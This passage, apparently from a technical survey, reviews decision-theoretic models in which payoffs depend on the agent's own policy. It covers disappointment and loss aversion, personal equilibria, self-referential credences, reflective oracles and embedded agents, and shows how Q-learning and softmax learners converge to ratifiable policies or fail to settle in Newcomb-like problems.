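In these models, the payoffs depend on everything the person expected, which v does not fully capture. Suppose one person expected to take the risk above and another expected to pay $75 for certain. Both plans have v = −75. If both people then get an unexpected offer of insurance for $70, the first gets −125 from insuring and −75 from taking the risk, while the second gets −65 from insuring and −37.5 from taking the risk.

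Older models of disappointment do use v alone. *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (Gul, 1991) adds one parameter, β, to expected utility theory to explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that expected utility theory cannot accommodate. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference point as the value of the lottery itself. An outcome with utility x counts as x if x is at or below v, and as (x + βv)/(1 + β) if x is above v. The lottery's value is the v that equals the average of these adjusted utilities. A positive β means the person dislikes disappointment more than she likes a pleasant surprise.

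For an even chance of 0 or 4 with β = 1, the equation is

v = ½ × 0 + ½ × (4 + v)/2 = 1 + v/4,

so v = 4/3, compared with an expected utility of 2. Bellini and colleagues show that the solution is always unique, and that it is the point at which the expected elation equals 1 + β times the expected disappointment. Here the elation is ½ × 8/3 = 4/3 and the disappointment is ½ × 4/3 = 2/3, which counts double. They also describe a learning process that would arrive at this number. If a system adjusts its estimate of a reward after each surprise, and adjusts twice as far after bad surprises as after good ones, its long-run estimate is 4/3 and not 2.

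Shalev's *Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (1997) gets the same value from a different equation. Outcomes of at least v count in full, and outcomes below v lose λ for every unit of shortfall. With λ = 1, the lottery gives v = ½ × 4 + ½ × (0 − v) = 2 − v/2, so v is again 4/3. The payoff falls as v rises in this equation and rises with v in Gul's, but it never rises as fast as v, so each equation has exactly one solution.

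Under the implicit definition, one has to solve an equation to evaluate each lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva's *Explicit representation of disappointment aversion* (2020) avoids this when β is positive. For each candidate v, one treats Gul's adjusted utilities as an ordinary utility function and finds the certain amount that is as good as the lottery. The lottery's value is the smallest of these amounts. For the lottery between 0 and 4, the amount is 2 − v/2 if v is below 4/3 and 1 + v/4 if v is above it, so the smallest is 4/3.

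Shalev proves that in games where all players decide once, at the same time, it makes no difference whether a player considering a deviation holds their reference point fixed or recalculates it. For a single agent, this means the ratifiable policies and the best policies are the same. This is because, as explained earlier, when no payoff rises as fast as v, there is only one ratifiable value, and it is the highest any policy can have. If λ = 1, a 50% chance of losing $100 is worth about −66.7. Shalev's agent buys insurance if the premium is below $66.70 and declines it if the premium is higher, whether it decides in advance or at the last moment. The conflict at $70 in Kőszegi and Rabin's model arises because their reference point is a whole lottery.

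This difference also shows in how the models treat randomising. Gul's theory belongs to a wider class introduced by Eddie Dekel. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) defines this class by an equation of the same form, in which the value of a lottery is the only v that equals the average of u(x, v) over the lottery's outcomes x. Economists call these betweenness preferences, because a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a mixture can be worse than both. Someone who plans to toss a coin between insuring for $70 and taking the risk has an expected utility of −78.75, compared with −70 for insuring and −75 for taking the risk, because the coin adds another way to be disappointed.

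### An existence proof for investors

If payoffs depend on a whole distribution, a single number can't describe what the agent expects, so the simple argument for a fixed point of h doesn't apply. *On the existence of personal equilibria* (Carassus and Rásonyi, December 2025) proves that personal equilibria exist for an investor who trades repeatedly in a market where it may be impossible to hedge every risk. Earlier results covered markets with a single trading step and markets where every risk can be hedged.

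The investor compares her final wealth with that of an independent copy, who follows the same strategy in a separate market with the same probabilities. A strategy is a personal equilibrium if, when the copy follows it, the investor can't do better by following a different one.

- There are finitely many trading steps, one risky asset and a bank account that pays no interest.
- Independent, bounded shocks drive the price. Each price change is a bounded function of the shocks so far and varies smoothly enough with them (the technical condition is Hölder continuity).
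- Whatever has happened before, the price has at least some fixed probability of rising by a minimum amount at the next step, and of falling by that amount.
- The investor's utility from wealth is smooth and bounded above, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
- The function for gains and losses is also smooth and bounded above. It is a straight line for losses and less steep for gains.

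Under these assumptions the investor has one best strategy against any copy, and it depends continuously on what has happened in the market. Carassus and Rásonyi can therefore use Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces. Unlike Kőszegi's athlete, the investor doesn't need to randomise, because she can adjust her investment by any amount and her best response changes without jumps.

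The smoothness assumption excludes the usual form of loss aversion, in which the slope changes abruptly at zero, as in the insurance example. Carassus and Rásonyi leave that case to future work. They also prove that a preferred personal equilibrium exists. Personal equilibria need not be unique, and it is not known whether preferred ones are.

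## How can an agent hold correct beliefs about its own choice?

To check whether a policy is ratifiable, an agent needs a belief about its own choice. Because the agent bases its choice partly on that belief, forming the belief can make it false.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an extreme case, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A program must choose between a safe option and a bet. The bet pays 1 if the program chooses the safe option on this problem, and nothing if it chooses the bet.

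| | The program chooses the safe option | The program chooses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bet | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the program never randomises and is logically omniscient, meaning it knows the result of every computation, including its own. If it is going to choose the safe option, it knows the bet is worth 1, so it bets instead. If it is going to bet, it knows the bet is worth 0, so it chooses the safe option. Both cases lead to a contradiction. Standard Bayesian decision theory requires an agent to be logically omniscient and to take the option worth more, so no agent can comply with it here.

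Being uncertain about its choice does not by itself give the program correct beliefs. If the program has credence x that it will choose the safe option, it values the bet at x. It bets if x is above 1/2 and plays safe if x is below 1/2. In both cases it makes the choice it considered less likely, so the more confident it is, the more wrong it is.

Randomising helps if the bet depends on a separate run of the program. If p is the probability of choosing the safe option, the bet has an act value of p, and the only ratifiable policy is p = 1/2, which is worth 1/2. The best policy is p = 3/4, which is worth about 0.56. But Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

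### Replacing beliefs with tested estimates

In this theory, an agent faces a long sequence of decision problems. In each one, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't need beliefs about the rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't define those rewards.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

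- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose such an agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer repeatedly. One hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. The agent always receives at least that much when it follows the recommendation, so it can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on its estimate is at least 1/2. To avoid overestimating, the agent must then earn at least 1/2 on average. The bet pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose the safe option in all but a vanishing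 fraction of rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 1. Every test of this hypothesis yields 0, so the agent can keep rejecting it as long as the agent retests it from time to time.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has a budget, which limits its bid. The winner determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis whose choices repeatedly earn less than it bid runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round so that it can be tested again. For example, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without limit, although the combined allowance per round shrinks to zero. Over a million rounds, the first hypothesis receives about 14.4. If it recommends the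 bet and must outbid a rival's 1/2, that pays for fewer than thirty failed tests.

In the limit, the agent earns at least L on average if it can easily identify an option whose reward is at least L. It also earns at least μ on average if some option's rewards average μ and are unpredictable given the agent's computing power. Suppose one option's reward is the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and the other's is 0.6. The standard theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit, which is infeasible. An agent that has faced many such choices learns to value remote digits at 1/2 and takes the 0.6. It also learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

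When two such agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee with a pure policy. One such pattern is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents care only about the current round, so they don't cooperate out of fear of retaliation. But the theorem shows only that suitable agents exist, not what a given pair will do.

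The theory gives no advice about a single, unrepeated decision. The agent also cannot be one of its own hypotheses, because covering every hypothesis computable within a time limit takes slightly longer than that limit. It still learns to estimate its rewards accurately, without modelling itself completely.

### Credences that make themselves true or false

An agent that does want a correct credence about its own choice faces the same difficulty as someone considering the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2". *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani 2014) discusses Caie's argument that no credence in this sentence can be calibrated. Calibration means, for instance, that 70% of the sentences to which someone gives credence 0.7 are true. But sentences of this kind are all true if the person's credence in them is below 1/2 and all false otherwise, so the proportion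 that are true never matches the credence. On Bas van Fraassen's account of rationality, the person is then irrational whatever credence they have, which Caie finds unwelcome.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about such sentences. This seems reasonable for someone who only has to consider the sentence, but it helps the program less, because the program still has to choose.

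Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Scott Garrabrant and others have developed, changes what counts as a belief. A belief is now a map b from credences to credences. If the agent held the credences p, then b(p) would be the accurate ones. For matters that the agent's credences do not affect, b gives the same answer whatever p is. The agent must satisfy two constraints:

1. It must settle on a fixed point, a p such that b(p) = p.
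2. Among the fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected payoff.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves's case "Leap" shows why the second constraint is useful. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and if his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x. So b(x) = x, and every credence is a fixed point. Accuracy alone doesn't determine what Bob should believe, since certainty of success and certainty of failure would both prove exactly right. Bob would rather get across, so under FixDT he should be certain that he will.

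For the self-referential sentence, b(x) is 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This map jumps from above x to below x without equalling it, so it has no fixed point. A continuous b must have one, by the same argument that guarantees a ratifiable value when payoffs are continuous. For example, if b falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0.49 to 0 at x = 0.51, the fixed point is x = 1/2. Brouwer's theorem extends the existence result to several propositions.

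Requiring continuity can be defended on the grounds that b describes what the agent believes, and an agent can know its own credences only so precisely. However, the agent may then settle on a wrong credence, because the original sentence is false if the agent's credence is exactly 1/2. As with Death's rule for ties, the solution makes sense only if the agent or the world is slightly imprecise.

A fixed point can be less accurate than other beliefs the agent could hold. In Greaves's "Embezzlement", Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague is guilty. The colleague can predict her credence in his guilt and, with a probability equal to that credence, has scrambled some files, leaving each statement in them as likely to be false as true. Suppose there are ten statements, and measure inaccuracy by squared error. If Charlie is certain of his guilt, her best credence in each statement is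 1/2, for a total error of 2.5. If she were certain of his innocence, the files would be intact and she could trust all ten statements, so her total error would be 1, from her false belief about his guilt. She would therefore be more accurate overall if she denied something she knows. FixDT forbids this, because he is guilty whatever she believes, so every fixed point has a credence of 1 in his guilt. Greaves's "Epistemic Imps" is similar. Emily could predict perfectly whether some mind-reading children will come out to play if she denied that there is a child in front of her.

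FixDT can treat the agent's own acts as further events that depend on its credences. Its recommendation then depends on how the acts depend on the credences. If the agent takes each act with a probability equal to its credence that it will take that act, every policy is a fixed point, so FixDT selects the best policy, which in Newcomb's problem is to one-box. If the agent instead always takes an act with the highest expected payoff given its credences, with ties broken so that those credences are correct, the fixed points are the ratifiable policies. FixDT then selects the best of these, as the preferred version of personal equilibrium does, which in Newcomb's problem means two-boxing. Requiring correct beliefs about oneself therefore does not settle whether to choose the best policy or a ratifiable one.

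### Which fixed points an agent can learn

So far, the agent has known how the world responds to its credences. An agent that has to learn this sees the world's response only at the credences it adopts, and FixDT lets it adopt only credences it believes are fixed points.

Suppose Bob gives some small weight w to the mistaken hypothesis that a credence of x gives him only an x/2 chance of success. His overall map from credence to chance is the weighted average, (1 − w/2)x, whose only fixed point is 0. Once he is certain of failure, both hypotheses predict failure, and he fails whenever he jumps. However many times he fails, he never learns that he would have made it across if he had been confident.

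Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. Suppose a robot's motor turns on with probability 3x² − 2x³, where x is the robot's credence that it will. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. At a credence of 0.6 the motor turns on 64.8% of the time, and at 0.4 it turns on 35.2% of the time. A robot that corrects its credence towards the observed frequency therefore moves away from the repelling fixed point at 1/2 and towards one of the attracting fixed points at 0 and 1.

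This robot learns to work its motor, but an attracting fixed point can also be bad. For example, a news network's forecasts of bank runs might frighten depositors, so that there are always 5% more runs than it forecast. A forecast of no runs would come true, but if the network forecasts any, honestly correcting its forecasts leads to more and more runs.

One reply is that attracting fixed points may be enough. Suppose an agent watches two switches without knowing which one follows its credences and which one a fair coin controls. If it thinks "up" is more likely than "down" for both, only the switch it controls will be up more than half the time, so it can learn which one that is.

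Any learner can miss a benefit it never looks for, such as a utopia that some absurd ritual would bring about. But an ordinary learner could at least try the ritual, whereas an agent following FixDT is not allowed to try out a credence that it thinks would be wrong.

An agent might detect a repelling fixed point without visiting it. The robot's credences turn out too high just below 1/2 and too low just above it, so if the response is continuous, there must be a fixed point in between. But the agent may not stay at the point after finding it. Predictions there are exactly right, so a hypothesis that keeps the agent there has no steady advantage over its rivals and could lose its influence through bad luck. Defenders of the approach doubt this, because such a hypothesis should gain influence whenever the agent's credence moves slightly away from the point. Neither side has proved its claim.

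A designer could instead make good fixed points attracting, for instance by building a motor that leans towards whichever outcome is better according to the agent's beliefs. But this moves part of the decision into the motor. In the limit, the motor carries out the act with the highest expected payoff, as in ordinary decision theory.

### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

The oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues designed for programs that predict one another also lets a program hold correct beliefs about itself. The oracle reports whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given number, and may answer at random if the probability equals that number.

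A program facing the Simplified Adversarial Offer could use the oracle as follows, where p is again its probability of choosing the safe option.

1. The bet is worth p and the safe option 1/2, so the program should bet if p is above 1/2.
2. A helper program runs the decision program once. It then outputs 1 with probability 3/4 if the decision program played safe, and with probability 1/4 if it bet. Overall, it outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + p/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when p is.
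3. The decision program asks the oracle whether the helper outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. It bets if the answer is yes and plays safe if it is no.

If p were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always bet, making p zero. If p were below 1/2, the program would always play safe, making p one. So p must be 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random, and everything is consistent if it says yes half the time. The program can estimate its own probability to any precision by asking further questions, but it can't get the definite answer at the threshold that it would need to prove the oracle wrong. Its belief about its choice is correct and its policy is ratifiable, but the best policy would be to play safe with probability 3/4.

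The same construction explains why several agents that use the oracle play a Nash equilibrium, even though each treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment. If one act is strictly better, the oracle's answer makes the agent take it, so an agent randomises only between equally good acts.

### Approximating the oracle

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, though it may be impossible to tell how close any guess is. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved this in 2016 for programs that output one of two symbols. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the result to any finite number of symbols and uses the extended result to solve a problem about players who learn.

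Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that they give some probability to what the other players actually do. This condition is hard to meet because the best response to beliefs about a class of strategies may lie outside that class, and adding it changes the beliefs and so the best response. The class of strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle avoids this regress because it includes the best responses to beliefs about the same class. Players using these strategies converge to near-equilibrium play in known repeated games. In unknown games, they can use Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it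 were true. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1, and these strategies are also limit-computable.

The new result is compatible with earlier theorems that seemed to rule it out. John Nachbar showed that players cannot always both learn to predict each other and respond well if their class of strategies meets certain conditions. One condition is that any randomising strategy in the class can be replaced by a pure one that it might have produced. The oracle's strategies break this condition, because one of them goes through the pure strategies in the class one by one, uses the oracle to find out what each would do, and does the opposite, so no pure strategy in the class always agrees with it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that tiny random changes to the payoffs would destroy the exact ties that make players willing to randomise. The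 new result avoids this problem because it covers only a countable class of games, which excludes arbitrary changes of this kind, and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the ties exact.

The paper concedes that it is hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts itself. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions and looks for the best next action given those predictions, but the original work on Self-AIXI had not shown that the agent's actual policy was among the ones it considered. A reflective oracle supplies a class of policies that includes the agent's actual policy.

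### Agents that treat themselves as part of the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Its agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which specifies how both the agent and everything else behave. The agent updates these beliefs on its own acts as well as on what it observes, so an act can be evidence about the other agents.

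In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let m be the probability that the two acts match, given either act. The expected payoff is 2m for cooperating and 3 − 2m for defecting, so the agent cooperates if m is above 3/4. The players choose independently in each universe, but their acts are correlated in the agent's beliefs because it is uncertain which universe it is in. If it assigns probability 1/2 to a universe where both players cooperate and 1/2 to one where both defect, then deciding to cooperate rules out the second universe, and m is 1.

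This is the form of evidential decision theory (EDT) that treats only the next act as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because today's large AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. They set aside functional decision theory and the version of EDT that treats the whole policy as evidence, because both are hard to formalise in their setting. Their agent must give every act a nonzero probability, because it could not work out what an act would indicate if it gave that act zero probability.

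An agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent if its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about everything else. Meulemans and colleagues argue that these two sets of beliefs should usually be connected, because similar agents are common. AI systems may come from the same base model, animals share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. A universe with similar agents also takes less information to describe, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect some similarity from the start.

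An agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth if it initially gives some probability to the actual universe. That universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's initial beliefs can change its behaviour and thus the universe those beliefs need to include. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle approach to meet this requirement. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which can make predictions about universes whose agents use the same inductor.

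Embedded agents have two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given how similar the agents actually are. Twins can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma in an embedded equilibrium, which they cannot do in a Nash equilibrium. In repeated games, agents whose hypotheses include the actual universe converge to approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

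The gap matters because the agents learn only about what actually happens. A twin that always cooperates will come to predict the cooperation correctly. But it cooperates because of what it believes its defection would indicate, and it never observes itself defect. That belief depends on universes to which it now gives almost no credence, and the belief could be wrong indefinitely. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent would have to keep testing a hypothesis that predicted a higher payoff from defecting, but the definition of a subjective embedded equilibrium doesn't require this.

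## What policies do learning agents settle on?

Many agents try acts, keep track of the payoffs, and come to favour the acts that have had high payoffs, without ever checking whether a policy is best or ratifiable. Bell and colleagues examined which policies this kind of learning leads to when the payoffs depend on the policy.

### How a value-based learner works

A value-based learner keeps an estimate, Q(a), of the value of each act a. (With several states, it keeps a separate estimate for each act in each state.) Each time it takes an act, it moves that act's estimate a fraction k of the way towards the payoff it received:

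new Q(a) = (1 − k) × old Q(a) + k × payoff.

With k = 0.1, for example, a payoff of 10 raises an estimate of 8 to 8.2. If k is 1/n on the nth try, the estimate is the average payoff so far. When the problem continues after the act, the learner adds a discounted estimate of later payoffs to the immediate payoff. Q-learning uses the highest estimate for any act in the next state, while SARSA uses the estimate for the act the learner takes there.

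The learner also needs a rule for choosing acts. The rule must allow exploration, because the learner can improve its estimate for an act only by trying that act. Two rules are common.

- *ε-greedy.* The learner takes the act with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise tries one of the others at random.
- *Softmax.* The learner gives each act a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the "temperature". If there are two acts and their estimates differ by 1, the learner takes the better-looking one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1.

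Learners usually explore less over time by letting ε or β shrink towards zero. If ε is 1/t at step t, the learner never stops exploring for good, but if ε is 1/t², it explores fewer than two times on average before stopping for good.

The estimate Q(a) does not record which policy the learner was following when it received each payoff. This is harmless if the payoffs don't depend on the policy. If they do, it mixes payoffs earned under different policies, and approaches the act value q_π(a) only if the learner stays close to π for long enough.

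### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Suppose the learner's policy converges to some policy π. Bell and colleagues prove that π must be ratifiable, in every state that the learner keeps visiting, if two conditions hold:

1. *The learner is greedy in the limit.* The probability that it takes an act whose estimate is at or very near the highest approaches 1.
2. *Its estimates are accurate in the limit.* If its policy converges to π, each Q(a) converges to q_π(a).

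This holds because if π gave positive probability to an act with less than the highest act value, the estimates would eventually show this. A greedy learner would then stop taking the act, so its policy would move away from π.

In Newcomb's problem, with a possible 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, a learner that settled on one-boxing would get about 10 each time. It would get about 15 whenever it experimented with two-boxing, so it would eventually switch. A learner that has settled on two-boxing gets 5, and nearly always gets nothing when it experiments with one-boxing, so it has no reason to change. So if the learner converges at all, it converges to two-boxing, which is the worst policy.

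The gap is even larger in the inspector problem, where the agent pays a fine for straying from an even split. A learner can converge only to a policy worth −24 in this problem, although the best policy is worth about 0.5.

According to Bell and colleagues, the accuracy condition holds in any continuous problem for learners that keep their estimates in a table, update them by Q-learning or SARSA with suitable learning rates, and try every act infinitely often. The theorem also covers learners that use a neural network instead of a table, as many modern systems do, provided that the network's estimates converge to the true act values.

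If exploration eventually stops, the estimates may be accurate only for the acts the learner still takes. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy the learner converges to must then be weakly ratifiable, as every pure policy is. A learner that stops exploring early may therefore keep one-boxing, but it could equally keep staying in Damascus, even though Death is there every time.

### Learners that never settle

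Every continuous problem has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city once ε is small, so it cannot converge if it keeps exploring. When it favours Damascus, Death goes there, its estimate for Damascus falls, and it switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens.

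A softmax learner can do better because it can hold a mixed policy. Bell and colleagues tested this in the asymmetric version of the problem, where going to Aleppo yields 5 even if Death is there. Going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, and it gives each city an act value of about 6.67. A softmax learner holds these probabilities only if its estimate for Aleppo exceeds its estimate for Damascus by β × ln 2. This gap shrinks to zero as β approaches zero, consistent with the true values being equal.

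In the experiment, the temperature after n steps was n to the power −c, so a larger c meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran the learner for 5,000 steps, 20,000 times for each value of c in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 times for each value in finer steps between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. (A learner that always went to Aleppo would have an estimate of about 5.)

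With slow enough cooling, the learner reliably found the mixed policy. The success rate consistently had a kink at c = 0.5 across experiments. A plausible explanation is that the random error in an average of n payoffs shrinks in proportion to n^−0.5. If the temperature falls faster than this, chance errors in the estimates can make the learner nearly certain to choose one action before it can correct them.

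Slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show this. It has three acts, arranged in a circle so that act 1 follows act 3, and the value of each act is

q(act) = probability of the next act + B × probability of the act itself.

If all three acts have a probability of at least 1/4, B is 8,788 times the product of the amounts by which the probabilities exceed 1/4. Otherwise, B is zero.

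The only ratifiable policy is to take each act a third of the time. It is also the best policy, worth about 2.03, whereas no policy outside the region where B applies is worth more than 1/3. But a learner that gets close to it moves away. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, for example, the acts are worth about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The most likely act looks best, so the learner takes it even more often. Once the learner leaves the region, the bonus disappears, and whichever act it favours, the act before that one in the circle has a higher payoff.

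Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in this problem if the learner never stops exploring, uses the same learning rate for all acts, and lets its temperature fall to zero. They also assume that the payoffs are random in a way that prevents exact ties between estimates. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the best policy here is ratifiable, but the learning process pushes the learner away from it.

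The same thing seems to happen in a more natural problem, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent draws its move from the same probabilities as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the agent plays each move a third of the time, each has an expected payoff of −3. If it plays rock with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each, the expected payoffs are −2.7 for rock, −2.6 for paper and −3.7 for scissors. Playing rock more often raises rock's expected payoff, because it leads to more draws, so the learner tends to move further from the even mixture.

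Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge in this game. Their evidence is five runs in which the learner used average past payoffs as its estimates and a temperature of 1/log t.

Convergence is not obviously desirable here, because the only ratifiable policy, the even mixture, is also the worst policy. Each pure policy, such as always playing rock, produces a draw every time and is worth 0. A learner that plays one move for a long stretch, then another, earns more than one that settles on the even mixture.

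Game theorists had seen similar behaviour in fictitious play, a learning process in which players respond to the past frequencies of each other's moves. If it converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it may not converge. It always converges in two-player zero-sum games, such as ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

### How often learners take each act in the long run

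A learner that keeps changing its policy may still take each act with a stable long-run frequency. Bell and colleagues prove three facts about such frequencies for problems with one decision point and learners whose policies come ever closer to being pure.

- All acts with positive long-run frequency have the same value when the agent always takes them. If always taking one act were worth more than always taking another, the learner would come to prefer it.
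- If there is more than one such act, each of them must be unstable. When the learner always takes that act, some other act is worth at least as much, since otherwise the learner would never leave it.
- Suppose the learner goes on trying some other act, but so rarely that its frequency approaches zero, and nearly all these trials happen while it is mainly taking one of the frequent acts. Then the rare act must look no better than the frequent acts in some of these trials, or become worse than them once the learner adopts it.

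In Death in Damascus, choosing each city half the time is consistent with these conditions, but this learner has not learned the best policy. Its policy is almost pure at any given moment, so Death is almost always in the city it chooses and it earns close to 0. Tossing a coin each time would produce the same frequencies and earn 5 on average.

In the asymmetric version, always going to Aleppo is worth 5 and always staying in Damascus is worth 0, so the learner cannot do both with positive frequency. If it explores in the way described above and its action frequencies converge, it ends up going to Aleppo almost always. It then earns about 5, compared with 6.67 under the best policy.

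These conditions also allow a learner to one-box almost all the time in Newcomb's problem, even though it cannot converge to one-boxing. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores 1% of the time, estimates payoffs by averaging past ones, and starts out one-boxing.

1. One-boxing pays about 10. The learner occasionally tries two-boxing and gets about 15, which raises its estimate for two-boxing above 10, so it switches.
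2. The predictor now expects two-boxing, which pays only 5. After one or two such payoffs the estimate falls below 10, and the learner goes back to one-boxing.
3. Each further experiment with two-boxing raises the estimate again, and another payoff of 5 soon lowers it.

The learner takes both boxes only about 2% of the time and earns about 9.9 on average. A learner that starts out two-boxing earns about 5 and stays there. The convergence theorem holds in both cases, but we can infer little from it about how well a learner that never converges will do.

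Bell and colleagues believe that even the frequencies fail to settle for ε-greedy learners in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, though again they have no proof. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learner stuck with each move for longer and longer before switching, so the overall proportions kept swinging.

### Learning the value of whole policies

A learner can avoid these difficulties by estimating the value of policies instead of acts. In Newcomb's problem, it could follow "always one-box" for a while and record an average payoff of 10, then follow "always two-box" and record an average of 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results, by Albert and Heiner and by Oesterheld, in which such learners converge to the best policy among those they consider.

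A learner that considers only pure policies will never find the even mixture in Death in Damascus. But if it includes mixed policies, the number to consider grows quickly with the number of acts. If probabilities come in steps of a hundredth, there are 101 policies for two acts, 5,151 for three and more than four trillion for ten. The learner must also follow each policy long enough for others to respond to it.

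An agent could avoid trying every policy by training a model to predict a policy's value from its action probabilities, so that experience with one policy informs the estimates for others. Bell and colleagues think this would work in principle, but they leave open whether it is practical.

Another family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly without comparing estimates of act values. Bell and colleagues leave these methods to future work, but the earlier division of the slope of V into a direct gain and a policy effect shows what a simple one would do. It makes an act more likely if the act's payoff was above average under the current policy, so on average it follows the direct gain and omits the policy effect. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing yields 5 more at every probability, so the method drifts towards two-boxing. It drifts towards defection in a prisoner's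 dilemma against a copy for the same reason.

To account for how the policy affects payoffs through the predictor, a method would have to change the policy slightly, wait for the predictor to respond, and then compare total payoffs. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* aims to account for this effect in environments that adapt to a deployed policy. Earlier methods aimed only to find a policy that repeated retraining leaves unchanged.

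In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues propose a way to test whether a learner takes account of its own behaviour. Their environments can simulate the learner and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that to perform well, a learner usually has to pay attention to whatever the environment's responses depend on, which here includes the learner itself.

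### An agent that prepares for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act when no available model of the world is exactly right. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each model a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some models without probabilities. It judges each policy by its expected payoff under the least favourable of these models and chooses the policy where that payoff is highest.

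In the implementation, each model consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a fixed amount b. Under a model, a policy with payoff f has the value λ × (the average of f under μ) + b. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds their value to b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later judgments consistent with the plan it made at the start.

The agent chose the best policy across predictor accuracies from 0.5 to 1 in the version of Newcomb's problem where the best policy changes from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55. Its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the theoretical optimum. The same approach found the best policy in the coordination game and in asymmetric Death in Damascus.

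But the agent had nothing to learn in the Newcomb test, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. Preparing for the worst case made no difference either, because the environment was fully known and there was only one model to consider. The agent succeeded because it compared policies and accounted for how the prediction depended on them. Any agent that calculated V(π) for the same list of policies would have done as well.

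The theoretical paper *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* includes the predicted policy in the state of the world. It treats any act that departs from a perfect prediction as a logical contradiction, at which the process stops. Bell and colleagues' model assigns a payoff to two-boxing when the predictor was certain of one-boxing, and the ratifiability test uses that payoff. If two-boxing is a contradiction in that case, it has no payoff to compare with that of one-boxing.

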